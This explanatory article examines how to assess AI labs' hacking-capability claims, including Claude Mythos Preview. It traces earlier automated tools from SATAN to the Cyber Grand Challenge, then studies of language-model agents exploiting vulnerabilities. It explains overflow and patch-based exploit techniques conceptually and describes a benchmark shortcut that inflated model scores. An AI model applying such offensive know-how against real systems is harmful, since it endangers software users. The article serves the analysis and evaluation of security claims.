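# How to judge AI labs' announcements of hacking capability in light of earlier automated hacking claims

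## How software flaws are found, exploited and counted

A vulnerability is a flaw in software that lets someone do something they should not be able to, such as read a stranger's messages or take over a company's server. An exploit is an input or program that uses a vulnerability to achieve an attacker's aim. Nearly every large program contains vulnerabilities that programmers introduced by accident, and both defenders and attackers search for them. Engineers have automated parts of that search for decades. AI companies now announce that their language models can do much of it unaided, as Anthropic did in April 2026 for Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic first gave that model to selected defenders through an initiative called Project Glasswing.

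Such announcements contain many counts, each referring to a particular stage in the life of a flaw. To distinguish the stages, suppose that a free, open-source library (code that other programs build in) reads image files. An image may have a caption, and the file records its length. The library sets aside 100 bytes of memory for the caption, then copies in as many bytes as the recorded length, without checking that the number is 100 or less. A 150-byte caption therefore overwrites 50 bytes of whatever is next in memory. Programmers call this a buffer overflow, one of a family of memory flaws common in the older languages C and C++. As long as the library's maintainers do not know about the flaw, it is a zero-day, meaning that no fix exists.

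### Five ways to find it

A human reviewer reads the code, stops at the copying step and asks where the length came from. Good reviewers understand what a program is for, which helps them find subtle flaws, but they are slow and they skip things. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic's technical account of the model, describes a buffer overflow that remained in the operating system FreeBSD for 17 years. The paper suggests that people pass over such code because they assume somebody has already checked it.

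Static analysis tools examine code without running it. Such a tool traces the caption length from the file to the copying step and warns that nothing compares it with 100. It can cover a whole program, but it has to approximate. If a distant part of the code does check the length, the tool may miss that check and raise a false alarm, and programmers who get hundreds of false alarms stop reading the warnings.

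A fuzzer runs the program on huge numbers of generated inputs and watches for crashes. Modern fuzzers usually start from valid files, alter them at random and keep the altered versions that reach new parts of the code. A fuzzer would probably find the caption flaw quickly, since any large length triggers it. Fuzzers do worse when a crash needs an unlikely combination of conditions. Carlini and colleagues give the example of FFmpeg, a video library with a flaw from 2010 that appears only when a single frame contains tens of thousands of separate sections. Frames in real video have a handful, and years of heavy fuzzing missed the flaw.

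Symbolic execution treats the input as a set of unknowns and solves for values that reach a given point in the program. The tool collects the conditions a file must meet to reach the copying step and adds the condition L > 100, where L is the caption length. It then passes these conditions to an equation solver, which returns a file that meets them all, for example one with L = 101. The difficulty is the number of routes through a program. A program with n independent yes-or-no branches can have 2ⁿ routes, so thirty branches can give more than a billion. People therefore mostly use the method on small pieces of code or to help a fuzzer past an obstacle.

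The newest method is a language-model agent, which is a model inside a harness (the code, tools and prompts that control what it reads, runs and reports). Carlini and colleagues put a program and its source code in a container with no internet connection and gave the model a paragraph that essentially asked it to find a vulnerability. The model read the code, picked out a possible flaw, ran the program to test for it, and ended with either a report or a statement that there was no bug. To spread the effort, the model first ranked every file from 1 to 5 by how likely it was to contain a flaw, and separate copies started on the top-ranked files. A final copy read each report and filtered out trivial ones. This method combines reading code, as a human reviewer does, with running the program to test it, as a fuzzer does. But a language model can write a fluent report about a flaw that does not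 exist.

### Confirming it

Whatever the method, the result at this stage is a candidate finding, which nobody outside the finder has confirmed. The glossary of Anthropic's public dashboard (Anthropic, 2026) defines the category broadly, as every distinct crash or hypothesis the model produced, before any sorting.

Crash detectors make memory flaws relatively easy to detect. *AddressSanitizer*, by Serebryany, Bruening and colleagues, describes the best-known detector, which has the same name. The compiler, which turns source code into a runnable program, surrounds each block of memory with a forbidden zone. The detector also keeps a table with one entry for every eight bytes of memory. An entry of 0 means the program may use all eight bytes, 1 to 7 means it may use only that many, and a negative number means it may use none. The program checks the relevant entry before each read or write.

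The caption's 100 bytes fill twelve groups of eight, with four bytes left over. Their entries are twelve zeros and a 4, followed by negative numbers for the forbidden zone. Byte 101 would be the fifth byte of a group that allows only four, so when the copying reaches it, the program halts and prints the line of code responsible. The detector also quarantines memory that the program has freed, so it catches most attempts to use that memory afterwards.

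These checks slow the program down (it ran 73% slower on average in the original tests). The detector catches an error only if some input triggers it, and it misses a stray write that lands far away, inside another valid block. It almost never raises a false alarm. The current manual, LLVM's *AddressSanitizer*, warns of false alarms only for one class of optional checks. A lab can therefore be very confident that the memory flaws it detects this way are real. Carlini and colleagues report that when Anthropic sent the makers of the Firefox browser 112 bugs found by an earlier model, every one was real.

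The detector proves that a memory error is real, but not that an attacker could reach it or gain anything from it. It confirmed the FFmpeg flaw, for example, but Carlini and colleagues still thought the flaw would be hard to turn into a working exploit.

Logic flaws are even harder to confirm automatically. For example, a website's login page might let in anyone who leaves the password blank. The program reads and writes only its own memory, nothing crashes, and every instruction runs as written. The code is flawed because it does something its designers didn't intend, but a detector has no record of their intentions, so somebody has to judge. Carlini and colleagues acknowledge that they lose their near-perfect check for logic flaws, so a success rate measured on memory flaws should not be assumed to apply to them.

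Labs usually report that success rate as a "true positive rate", the share of reviewed findings judged to be real. Anthropic's version also counts duplicates and findings that the maintainers decline to fix. Even at a rate of 90%, many findings may therefore lead to no new fix.

### Exploiting it, and breaking in

So far the caption flaw only crashes an image viewer. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), a research group's review of the public evidence, warns against conflating finding flaws with developing exploits. To turn this flaw into an exploit that runs commands on the victim's machine, an attacker must control what the 50 extra bytes overwrite, which modern systems make difficult. One common defence shuffles the locations of code and data in memory, so the attacker doesn't know where to write. Getting past it usually takes a second flaw that reveals those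 locations.

Mythos Preview's record in Linux shows how wide the gap between finding a flaw and exploiting it can be. According to Carlini and colleagues, the model found a number of flaws that allowed forbidden writes to the core of the system. An attacker could trigger many of these from another machine, but after several thousand scans the model had not exploited any of them remotely. It succeeded when it started with an ordinary user account on the machine, in nearly a dozen cases by chaining two to four flaws together. With the FreeBSD overflow, by contrast, Anthropic's researchers might have expected from the source code that a standard defence would block an attack, and only the attempt to exploit the flaw showed that the defence did not apply.

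An exploit gives an attacker one machine. To break into a defended network, the attacker must then find out what else is there, collect passwords and move from machine to machine without being caught by the people watching the network. Much of this requires no new vulnerability, because old flaws, careless settings and stolen passwords are often enough. Researchers test these skills separately, on cyber ranges. Epoch AI describes the UK AI Security Institute's ranges as simulated networks in which an agent must complete a whole chain of attacks. A model could be good at finding zero-days but bad at working its way through a network, or the reverse.

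### Rating, reporting and repairing it

The defenders now have to decide how severe the caption flaw is. They would usually use the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which turns the answers to a set of standard questions into a score from 0 to 10. The questions include whether an attacker can reach the flaw over a network, whether they need an account or a victim who opens a file, and how much damage follows. Scores of 7 or more count as high, and 9 or more as critical. The answers involve judgement, and Anthropic's dashboard keeps separate severity ratings from the model, the outside security firm and the maintainer.

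The finder then reports the flaw privately to the maintainers. OpenAI's *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy*, for example, lists the likely impact, the affected versions and, where possible, steps or a small program to reproduce the problem. A security engineer reviews reports from automated systems before they go out. Keeping the details private while the maintainers work on a fix is called coordinated disclosure, and finders differ on how long to do this.

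- Google's Project Zero, a team that hunts for zero-days, allows 90 days for a fix and, if the fix comes in time, 30 more for users to install it. Willis (2025) added a trial under which the team announces within about a week that a report exists, without the details.
- Anthropic also works to a 90-day deadline, but for reports from January 2027, Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* cuts it to 30 days for high and critical flaws and 45 for the rest. If attackers are already using a flaw, the target is seven days. After a fix appears, Anthropic generally waits another 30 days before it publishes full technical details.
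- OpenAI sets no deadline by default, as OpenAI's *Scaling coordinated vulnerability disclosure* explains.

A lab that announces flaws within weeks of finding them cannot show most of its evidence until the disclosure deadlines have passed. Before then, readers can infer very little from missing details.

Deadlines seem to get flaws fixed. Google Project Zero (2019) reported that vendors had fixed 1,629 of the flaws it found within 90 days and 238 more in a 14-day grace period, and had left only 60 unfixed. But one team of specialists found those flaws at human speed, so the figures don't show whether a few volunteers could fix flaws as fast as a machine finds them.

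When the library's maintainers release their fix, the flaw becomes an N-day, a publicly known vulnerability that attackers can still use against systems that haven't been updated. Makers of other programs must add the repaired library to their products, and then users and administrators must install the new versions. Meanwhile, attackers can study the fix to learn what was wrong. Organisations are slow to update, with a median time to patch a vulnerability fully of 43 days, up from 32 a year earlier, according to the telecoms company Verizon's annual report, quoted by CyberScoop. *US shortens cyber fix window to three days as AI threats rise* (Satter, 2026) reports that in June 2026 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) gave civilian federal agencies three days to deal with the most serious cases, partly because hackers now use AI.

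### Counting it

The caption flaw should also get a CVE number, which identifies it in the public catalogue of known vulnerabilities. Under the CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026), the authorised body closest to the product, often its maker, gets the first chance to assign the number. That body must publish the record within 72 hours of making the number public. If five hundred programs contain the same faulty library code, they share one number. A flaw gets no number if nobody intends to make it public.

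A CVE count thus leaves out flaws that are still private and flaws fixed without public notice. Of 97 flaws that maintainers had patched, 88 had a CVE number or an equivalent notice on the code-hosting site GitHub, according to a May 2026 tally by Anthropic quoted in a post at Openwall (2026), which hosts security mailing lists. The other nine would not appear in any such count. The total was also rising well before Mythos Preview. Submissions grew by 263% between 2020 and 2025, according to NIST (2026), the US standards institute, which no longer adds details to every entry in its own database. Estimates of an AI model's contribution to a later rise therefore need to subtract the growth already under way.

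Severity scores describe how bad an attack would be, but not how likely one is or how many exposed machines run the software. They also rate flaws one at a time, while attackers can combine several minor ones into a serious attack. In its June directive, CISA (2026) therefore tells agencies to prioritize flaws by exposure to the internet, known attacks, how easily attackers can automate the exploit, and how much control it would give them.

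A separate list, the Known Exploited Vulnerabilities catalogue, covers flaws that attackers are known to have targeted. CISA's *Reducing the Significant Risk of Known Exploited Vulnerabilities* sets three conditions for entry: a CVE number, reliable evidence that someone has used the flaw against a real system without permission, and a clear remedy. Failed attempts count, but scanning and researchers' demonstrations do not. The list reflects actual harm much more closely than the other counts, but it omits undetected attacks and does not show how many victims there were. Listing a flaw also does not guarantee that organisations will fix it. The more than 13,000 organisations in Verizon's data had fully fixed only 26% of the listed flaws in 2025.

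Suppose a lab announces that its model has found a thousand flaws like the one in the image library. Finding a flaw is only the first of many steps that lead to a repair or an attack. People who have to plan around the announcement want to know how many more repairs, and how many more successful attacks, there will be over the next year or two than if the model had never existed.

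## What followed the automated hacking milestones of 1995 to 2016

Forecasters can estimate how much effect a new hacking capability will have by starting from what happened after earlier ones. They use the term "reference class" for a set of past cases similar enough to supply a starting probability for a new one. The older cases of automated hacking run from a network scanner in 1995 to a contest between machines in 2016, before language models could do any of this work. Readers can compare these cases on six points: what people claimed about the tool, the conditions under which it worked, what its makers released, when defenders widely used it, when attackers did, and which prediction failed.

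### SATAN, 1995

In 1995 the security specialists Dan Farmer and Wietse Venema released the Security Administrator Tool for Analyzing Networks, or SATAN. Fisher wrote in *A Look at SATAN* that the tool moved systematically through part of the internet, probed every system that answered and listed the weaknesses for the user. Farmer and Venema described it in their announcement, *What SATAN Is* (1995), as an aid for administrators. It reported problems without exploiting them and came with a tutorial on each type of problem.

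The press expected something much worse. On the day of the release, The Independent repeated an industry newspaper's comparison of it to "mailing assault rifles to 5,000 random homes". Farmer and Venema had planned a staggered release, similar to Anthropic's later one for Mythos Preview. Under their schedule, which survives in a mailing-list post titled *Summary*, selected expert sites would get the program on 24 February, selected major sites on 15 March and everyone else on 5 April. CERT, a centre that coordinates responses to attacks, published an advisory titled *Security Administrator Tool for Analyzing Networks (SATAN)* (1995) two days before the public release.

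Two days after SATAN's release, Klaus (1995) remarked sarcastically in *SATAN ATTACKS EVERYWHERE* that the internet had survived. He doubted that many attackers would bother with SATAN because it was so large that its demonstration had crashed a machine with 16 megabytes of memory. However, Klaus had a competing scanner, and two days was little time for attacks to appear.

The publisher O'Reilly later released a handbook for administrators who used SATAN, so at least some administrators adopted it. Nobody seems to have counted those users, or the break-ins that began with a SATAN scan. The predicted instant havoc did not happen, but the milder prediction that scanners would gradually help unskilled attackers remains untested.

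### Exploits made from patches, 2008

In 2008, Brumley, Poosankam and colleagues showed in *Automatic Patch-Based Exploit Generation is Possible* that a machine could do much of the work of studying a security update to find the flaw it fixes.

A simplified version of their example shows how. A program receives an even number n and sets aside n + 2 bytes of memory. It stores numbers in 32 bits, so a total of 2³² wraps round to zero. If n is 2³² − 2, the program therefore sets aside no memory at all, then writes to it anyway. The update adds a check that the amount set aside, s, is larger than n. The automated system compares the two versions, finds the new check and asks an equation solver for an input that fails it:

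n is even, s = n + 2 (mod 2³²), and s ≤ n

The only solution is n = 2³² − 2, which is the input an attacker wants. The system then runs that input on the old version to confirm that something goes wrong.

Brumley and colleagues tried this on five Microsoft programs and succeeded on all five, taking between 28 seconds and a little over six minutes for each. They limited their claim to flaws that a patch fixes by adding a missing check. They predicted that whoever received an update first could attack computers that didn't have it yet, since it took about 24 hours for 80% of Windows computers even to check for a new one. They wanted Microsoft and others to immediately begin rethinking how they distribute updates. They proposed, among other things, sending out encrypted updates and then releasing the short key to everybody at once.

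ISC, a group that monitors internet attacks, published an alarmed post titled *The Patch Window is Gone*. The security firm Errata Security rebutted such alarm in *Automatic patch-based exploit generation* (2008). It pointed out that the researchers counted any input that broke a safety rule as an "exploit", even if it only caused a crash and was not a working attack. Errata Security listed five steps between an update and a working attack, and thought that the new system automated only one of them, usually the quickest. It also said that skilled people already did the whole job by hand, often within 24 hours of an important update.

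That criticism was a little too harsh. In three of the five cases, Brumley and colleagues did take control of the program, by launching the attack repeatedly until the layout of memory suited it. But Errata Security was right that a hard step could remain. When the flaw was in a library, the system's output could be values to pass to one of the library's functions, and the attacker would still have to find a way to get those values to the function.

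The public record seems to contain no clear case of criminals using the 2008 system from Brumley and colleagues, and updates still went out in stages. Eighteen years later, however, CISA set its three-day deadline for urgent repairs. Brumley and colleagues had identified a real danger long before it changed policy, so a forecaster who dismissed it in 2008 would have been right for many years before turning out to be wrong.

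### AEG and Mayhem, 2011 and 2012

Brumley's group next removed the need for a patch. In a talk on automatic exploit generation (AEG), Brumley (2011) described the goal as taking a program, finding its bugs and showing that an attacker could exploit them. A year later the group presented Mayhem, which did this for compiled programs without source code.

Mayhem relied on symbolic execution, so it had to handle the huge number of paths through a program. Mayhem's creators developed a method that follows a single path until it branches, then summarizes both branches in one formula (Musca, 2016, *The Cyber Grand Challenge*).

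Brumley (2018) reported that he and his colleagues ran Mayhem on 37,391 programs, every program available for the Debian version of Linux. It found 13,875 new bugs and produced 250 exploits that would let an attacker run commands. Brumley put the cost at 28 cents per bug and $21 per exploit, and contrasted this with a human hacker who had made $145,000 from three exploits.

The 250 exploits are impressive, but they correspond to fewer than 2% of the bugs. The price comparison is also weaker than it looks, because it compares the cost of computing with a person's earnings, and an exploit for an obscure utility is worth far less than one for a well-defended product. Heelan writes in *PhD Thesis* that exploit generators before 2016 mostly dealt with simple overflows on the stack, where a program keeps its short-term data. He thought their design was unlikely to extend to more complex flaws or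 to programs with modern defences.

### Fuzzers in daily use

Microsoft's SAGE also used symbolic execution but attracted much less attention. *Automated Whitebox Fuzz Testing* (Godefroid 2017) dates SAGE's first internal release to April 2007 and credits it with finding dozens of new security bugs, most of which other fuzzers and static analysis had missed.

VDA Labs' *using next generation fuzzing* (2020), a set of training slides, illustrates why with a function that takes two numbers, x and y, and fails only if x is exactly 100,000 and less than twice y. Each random 32-bit value a fuzzer tries for x has about a one in four billion chance of being 100,000. SAGE could solve for values that meet both conditions, such as x = 100,000 and y = 50,001.

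*Billions and Billions of Constraints*, by Bounimova, Godefroid and Molnar, reports over 500 machine-years of SAGE use between 2007 and 2013. It also gives SAGE's best-known result, which is that it found one-third of all the bugs discovered by file fuzzing (feeding programs altered files) during the development of Windows 7. That is not a third of all the flaws in Windows 7, but it is unusually good evidence because, according to VDA Labs, testers typically ran SAGE last, so it found bugs that the other methods had already missed. Few numbers in AI labs' announcements come so close to measuring what a tool added.

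Microsoft used SAGE only internally until 2016, when it began offering the tool to outside customers through a cloud testing service called Project Springfield. Michal Zalewski, by contrast, made his fuzzer AFL free to everyone in 2013, and he popularized the method of altering inputs and keeping those that reach new parts of the code. In December 2016 Google launched OSS-Fuzz, which runs AFL and similar tools continuously on open-source projects. Chang, Arya and colleagues (2017) reported in *OSS-Fuzz* that after five months the service covered 47 projects, ran 10 trillion test inputs a day, and had found over 1,000 bugs and 264 potential vulnerabilities.

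By August 2023 OSS-Fuzz had helped fix over 10,000 vulnerabilities and 36,000 bugs in 1,000 projects, according to its own description on Ecosyste.ms. *OSS-Fuzz Delivers Continuous Fuzzing for 1,000+ OSS Projects* puts the totals for May 2025 at over 13,000 vulnerabilities and 50,000 bugs. That is an increase of roughly 140 vulnerabilities a month, though both totals are round numbers. OSS-Fuzz was still reporting flaws in April 2026, when the Vulners database listed a new buffer overflow from it.

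This kind of fuzzing reaches only code for which someone has written a fuzz target, a small program that feeds in the inputs. SC Media reported that when Google had a language model write more fuzz targets, fuzzing covered over 370,000 more lines of code and found 26 more bugs.

Attackers were using fuzzing soon after defenders, and possibly before them. *SAGE* (Godefroid, Levin and Molnar, 2012), published before AFL existed, named simple fuzzing as one of the two main ways hackers found vulnerabilities at the time.

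### DARPA's Cyber Grand Challenge, 2016

The Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, announced the Cyber Grand Challenge in October 2013. DARPA wanted machines that could find flaws in unfamiliar programs, prove them with an attack and repair them, all without human help. Over 100 teams entered. In the qualifying round each machine had 24 hours to work on 131 programs, and seven machines went on to the final in Las Vegas on 4 August 2016.

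DARPA had built a special operating system, DECREE, for the contest. *Cyber Grand Shellphish* (Team Shellphish, 2017) explains that a program on DECREE could make only seven kinds of request to the operating system. Ordinary operating systems accept hundreds. A DECREE program could stop, send data, receive it, wait for it, obtain memory, release it or ask for random numbers. It could not store files. Many members of Shellphish, which finished third, thought this simplicity did more than anything else to make the contest possible with the technology of the day.

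*House Rules* (Price, Zhivich and colleagues, 2018), an account by the contest's designers, describes the programs as simple too, and much smaller than most real network services. The programmers had planted flaws in them and had to supply a working attack for each one. The machines were therefore searching programs known to contain flaws, whereas a reviewer of real software doesn't know whether there is anything to find.

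In each round, a machine's score for each program was

100 × availability × security × evaluation

Availability ranged from 0 to 1 and fell if a repair slowed the program down or broke it. Security was 2 if no opponent successfully attacked the machine's copy that round, and 1 otherwise. Evaluation rose from 1 to 2 with the share of the six opponents that the machine attacked successfully. A perfect round thus earned 400 points, but a machine that did nothing still got 200 for a program if no opponent broke into it, and 100 if one did. Installing a repair took the program offline for a round, which scored zero, so a repair raised the machine's total score only if attacks would otherwise have continued for several rounds.

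Attacks were rare, and the seven machines proved flaws in only 20 of the 82 programs. Shellphish's machine, Mechanical Phish, repaired nearly every program anyway, and the team estimates that it lost about 17,000 points by doing so. It would have come second if it had made no repairs.

Shellphish then calculated that a team that connected its machine and let it sit idle would have come third, with 255,678 points. *the only winning move* (fuzyll, 2016), a separate analysis of the raw data, also put the idle machine third, with 258,500. Both scores may be too high, because some attacks that failed against repaired programs would have worked against the idle machine. Shostack, in *Cyber Grand Shellphish*, thought it unfair to judge DARPA or the contest on this result, which was hard to foresee.

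Mayhem, entered by its creators' company ForAllSecure, won $2 million with 270,042 points. That was 47% of the maximum, while doing nothing would have earned 45%. Mayhem successfully attacked ten programs in the first 49 rounds, then stopped working properly and was offline for most of the second half, which fuzyll blames on delays in receiving data. It kept its early lead partly because doing nothing scored so well.

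Still, the machines did things that none had done in public before. DARPA had included copies of famous flaws, and six of the seven machines repaired the one behind SQL Slammer, a worm that infected 75,000 systems in under ten minutes in 2003. Six also repaired a copy of Heartbleed, a flaw that had exposed much of the web, according to Dark Reading. The repairs took minutes. In a message quoted by Auto (2017), in *Re*, the organiser Chris Eagle said that the machines had found flaws that nobody had planted in at least five programs. However, most of the flaws they found were simple stack overflows, and Eagle counted only one real success against the harder kind of memory flaw.

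Mechanical Phish also shows that a test can be a poor predictor of performance on new programs. Fewer than 2% of its repairs to programs from the qualifying round broke the program or slowed it too much. In the final, Shellphish had to withdraw 17 of 78 repairs, or 22%.

Mayhem then played against people at DEF CON, the hacking conference next door. LegitBS, which organised the human contest, ran it on DECREE with DARPA's scoring so that the machine could take part. Mike Walker, who ran the Grand Challenge, told DARPA (2016) that any finish except last place would be shocking. Mayhem finished last of 15, with 72,047 points against 73,368 for the team above it and 113,555 for the winners. LegitBS (2016) said that it had often pulled ahead of human teams during the game. Because the scoring rewarded idleness, the narrow gap between Mayhem and the team above it is only weak evidence that Mayhem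 was nearly as good as people.

### What people expected of the contest, and what came of it

Walker was less cautious about the longer term. In DARPA's *“Mayhem” Declared Preliminary Winner of Historic Cyber Grand Challenge* (2016), he called the contest "just the beginning of a revolution in software security" and compared it with the Wright brothers' first flight. He hoped it would help to end attackers' built-in advantage over defenders. DARPA's programme page, *CGC*, lists expert-level software analysis and repair, at machine speed and across whole organisations, among the expected benefits. Some journalists went further. ForAllSecure's *Mayhem Wins DARPA CGC* collects the headlines, including one in The Register about machines coming for security researchers' jobs.

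*Cyber Grand Challenge contrasts today's cybersecurity risks*, a commentary from the Washington research institute Brookings, argued that a machine that writes repairs in seconds would not remove the other delays in fixing software. Most organisations cannot repair the software they use, because the vendor controls the code. When a fix does arrive, the security team may have to wait for a weekly or monthly slot to install it, and organisations are reluctant to disturb old servers that do important work. The commentary predicted that the contest's code would speed up the search for bugs, which would help attackers at least as much as defenders.

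So far the doubts have proved more accurate than the hopes. DARPA released the code that the machines had produced in the final, and Shellphish published its entire system. But *The Mechanical Phish*, Shellphish's accompanying notes, warns that the system is extremely complicated and has an absurd number of components. The security firm Trail of Bits did better with Cyberdyne, another entrant. In *The Past, Present, and Future of Cyberdyne*, Goodman and Dinaburg (2018) describe the work needed before the firm could use Cyberdyne to audit real applications for clients.

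Mayhem had the most success afterwards. By 2020 the internet company Cloudflare and the US Air Force, Navy and Army were using it, and the Pentagon had awarded ForAllSecure a $45 million contract to extend its use, according to SoS-VO's *This Bot Hunts Software Bugs for the Pentagon*. It had found flaws in the control software of a passenger aircraft and in OpenWRT, which runs on millions of networking devices. Brumley, by then the company's chief executive, said Mayhem was meant to make experts more productive, not to replace them. It still worked only on Linux programs, as Packet Storm's *This Bot Hunts Software Bugs For The Pentagon* notes, and one of its two methods was fuzzing.

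DARPA later returned to the idea with its AI Cyber Challenge, whose systems have also been hard to reuse. According to the abstract of a March 2026 paper listed by Vulners, all seven are "largely unusable" despite their open code.

### Two lessons people draw from this record

| Milestone | Claim | Conditions | Released | Wide use by defenders | Use by attackers | Failed prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
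| SATAN, 1995 | Shows administrators known weaknesses | Reports them without breaking in | Free program, after a staged release | Some use, no counts | No counts | Havoc on release |
| Exploits from patches, 2008 | Exploits within minutes of an update | Five Microsoft programs, missing checks only | Published method | No sign of it | No clear case, but common by hand | The patch window is gone |
| AEG and Mayhem, 2011–12 | Finds bugs and proves them exploitable | Mostly simple stack overflows | Papers, later a commercial product | US military by 2020 | No clear case | None definite enough to test |
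| SAGE, 2007 | Finds bugs that other tools miss | Windows programs that read files | Internal at first, offered to outside customers from 2016 | Within Microsoft, from 2007 | No sign of it | None found |
| AFL, 2013, and OSS-Fuzz, 2016 | More secure open-source software | Code with a fuzz target | Free tool, free service | 2016–17 | Simpler fuzzers by 2012 | None found |
| Cyber Grand Challenge, 2016 | Machine-speed defence is possible | Seven-request system, small programs, planted flaws | Contest data, one full system | Mayhem only, by 2020 | No clear case | Machines replace security researchers |

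The demonstrations themselves have held up well, though the table gives some support to the common lesson that they overstate how much will change in the near term. Nobody seems to have shown that the patch-based exploits failed or that the machines in Las Vegas did not repair Heartbleed. The errors came when people extended a result to harder conditions, such as from DECREE to a company's network, or to a later stage, such as from writing a repair to getting it installed. The people who made these errors had often not built the tool. Farmer and Venema made modest claims for SATAN, and Walker correctly forecast that Mayhem would finish last. Walker gave no date for his "revolution", so nothing in the following years could have refuted it.

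Forecasts can also be too low. A straight-line projection from OSS-Fuzz's first five months would have given about 5,300 vulnerabilities by May 2025, but the total was over 13,000. Much of the difference probably comes from the growth from 47 projects to 1,000. A demonstration of a fuzzer on one program would not have shown how many projects would sign up for a free, continuous service.

The other lesson is that unglamorous tools such as fuzzers changed practice more than the contests did. Public records show thousands of repaired vulnerabilities from fuzzing and only a few named flaws from the contest systems. But Google publishes a running total for OSS-Fuzz, while the armed forces have no reason to say what Mayhem found in their software. OSS-Fuzz may also owe as much of its success to Google's money and computers as to its method. The two groups overlap too, since all seven finalists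 in the Grand Challenge used AFL, and Mayhem combined fuzzing with symbolic execution. The record fits the lesson fairly well, but it can't show how widely Mayhem would have spread if somebody had offered it free to every open-source project.

The six rows are also not six independent cases. Brumley worked on the patch-based exploits, AEG, Mayhem and the winning entry in the Grand Challenge, so half the table comes from one research group. People remember these tools because they caused alarm or succeeded, so a tool that was announced and then ignored would be missing from the table. A forecaster can therefore take only a rough starting probability from it.

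There is even less evidence about attackers. The table's column for them gives a rough date for only one kind of tool, simple fuzzers, and that date comes from researchers at Microsoft. Criminals and spies rarely explain how they found a flaw, and an intrusion looks much the same to the victim whether a person or a program found it. The blanks in that column are therefore poor evidence that attackers were slow to adopt these tools.

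## What followed the first language-model hacking claims, 2024 to 2025

Mayhem and its rivals took teams of specialists years to build. In April 2024 a group at the University of Illinois reported that GPT-4, a general-purpose model from OpenAI, could exploit flaws in real software with only 91 lines of supporting code. Four more results followed over the next sixteen months, and people still cite all five in arguments about AI and hacking. Newer models have surpassed these results, but enough time has passed to check the conclusions people drew from them.

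### GPT-4 and fifteen known flaws, April 2024

In *LLM Agents can Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities*, Fang, Bindu and colleagues (2024) tested GPT-4 on 15 N-days, which they call one-days. All were in open-source software, mostly websites and web tools, and the researchers kept only flaws they could reproduce. The model had a browser, a terminal, a code interpreter and web search. In the main test, it also had the public description of each flaw.

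GPT-4 exploited 13 of the 15 vulnerabilities (87%) in at least one of five attempts. Individual attempts succeeded 40% of the time and cost $3.52 on average, or $8.80 per success. Nine other models, including GPT-3.5, exploited none. Without the vulnerability descriptions, GPT-4 identified the right vulnerability in five cases but exploited only one (7%). Fang and colleagues concluded that finding a vulnerability is harder than exploiting it.

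Chris Rohlf, a security researcher who had already criticised the same group's earlier paper on hacking websites, replied to the new one in *No, LLM Agents can not Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities* (2024). He reported finding public exploits for 11 of the flaws. Most were a few lines long, and the official catalogue entries linked to them, so an agent with web search could have fetched them. When Rohlf gave GPT-4 one description and no web access, it failed because the description left out a detail that the public exploit contained. He could not check what the agent had done because Fang and colleagues had released neither their code nor the model's outputs. They had also withheld the prompt from the public at OpenAI's request.

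This objection is strong against the claim that GPT-4 wrote its own exploits, but weaker against the claim that it could carry out attacks, because criminals can also search the web. The nine models that failed had the same tools, so web search alone was not enough. If Rohlf found exploits for 11 flaws and GPT-4 succeeded on 13, at least two successes involved flaws for which he had found none. Still, results on 15 flaws that were easy enough to reproduce are a poor guide to how GPT-4 would perform on the many thousands published each year.

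The result without descriptions soon looked out of date. Two months later, in *Teams of LLM Agents can Exploit Zero-Day Vulnerabilities*, the same group (Zhu, Kellermann and colleagues, 2024) reported on teams of cooperating agents, in which different agents could try different kinds of attack. On 14 real flaws, the teams improved on earlier agents by a factor of up to 4.3. The flaws were zero-days only in that the agents had no description of them. By 2026 the security company Forescout had found that every model it tested could complete vulnerability research tasks and that half could write working exploits unaided.

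### Project Naptime, June 2024

Meanwhile, Meta had published the CyberSecEval 2 benchmark, which included small generated programs with memory flaws. Each model received a program's source code and had to reply with an input that would trigger the flaw, without running anything or writing out its reasoning. The models did badly, and Meta's researchers concluded that they were unlikely to disrupt attack or defence "in their present states".

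Glazunov and Brand (2024), of Google's Project Zero, thought the test unrealistically hard, because human researchers form a guess, try it and correct it. Their system, Naptime, gave the model a code browser, a debugger and a way to run Python, and checked its answers automatically. The model could make up to 20 attempts, each with up to 16 steps. The top score rose from 0.05 to 1.00 on the buffer overflow test and from 0.24 to 0.76 on a harder test of memory flaws. GPT-4 Turbo, which Meta had also tested, achieved both of the new top scores.

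Those headline figures combine the effect of better tools with the effect of more attempts. Glazunov and Brand also published the numbers that separate the two:

| GPT-4 Turbo's score | Meta's prompt, 1 attempt | Meta's prompt, 20 attempts | Naptime, 1 attempt | Naptime, 20 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buffer overflow | 0.02 | 0.20 | 0.71 | 1.00 |
| Memory flaws, corrected | 0.26 | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0.55 |

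On the overflow test, the tools made a large difference even with a single attempt. On the harder test, they added little until the model could try repeatedly. The second row is marked "corrected" because Glazunov and Brand noticed that some of the programs crashed on certain unexpected characters, which gave the model an easy way to pass. Removing this shortcut lowered the score from 0.76 to 0.55. Adding one sentence that told the model to find and exploit a vulnerability raised the overflow score of Google's small Gemini 1.5 Flash from 0.26 to as much as 0.72.

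Meta had therefore badly underestimated what an existing model could do. Its practical conclusion held up better, at least for a while. Glazunov and Brand themselves wrote that the tools needed substantial progress before they affected researchers' daily work, partly because every benchmark program contains a flaw, while real code may not. Naptime's successor, Big Sleep, later found a flaw in a widely used program. Even then, its team thought a fuzzer built for the same target would probably do at least as well, in a passage quoted by Hasnain, in *From Naptime to Big Sleep*.

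### o3 and the Linux kernel, May 2025

The progress that Project Zero wanted took about a year. Sean Heelan, whose thesis covered the early exploit generators, had found a flaw by hand while checking the part of the Linux kernel that shares files over a network. He used that flaw to test OpenAI's o3. In *How I used o3 to find CVE-2025-37899*, Heelan describes giving the model about 3,300 lines of code 100 times, with no tools.

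o3 found the flaw in 8 runs and reported no bug in 66, and 28 reports were false alarms. These figures add up to 102 rather than 100, so one must be slightly off or some runs were counted twice. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 found the flaw in 3 of 100 runs, and Sonnet 3.5 never found it. Heelan reads this as o3 doing two to three times better than Sonnet 3.7, but a gap of 8 to 3 could easily be due to chance.

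A success rate of 8% is more useful than it sounds, because runs are easy to repeat. If they are independent, the chance of at least one hit in 25 runs is

1 − 0.92²⁵ ≈ 0.88

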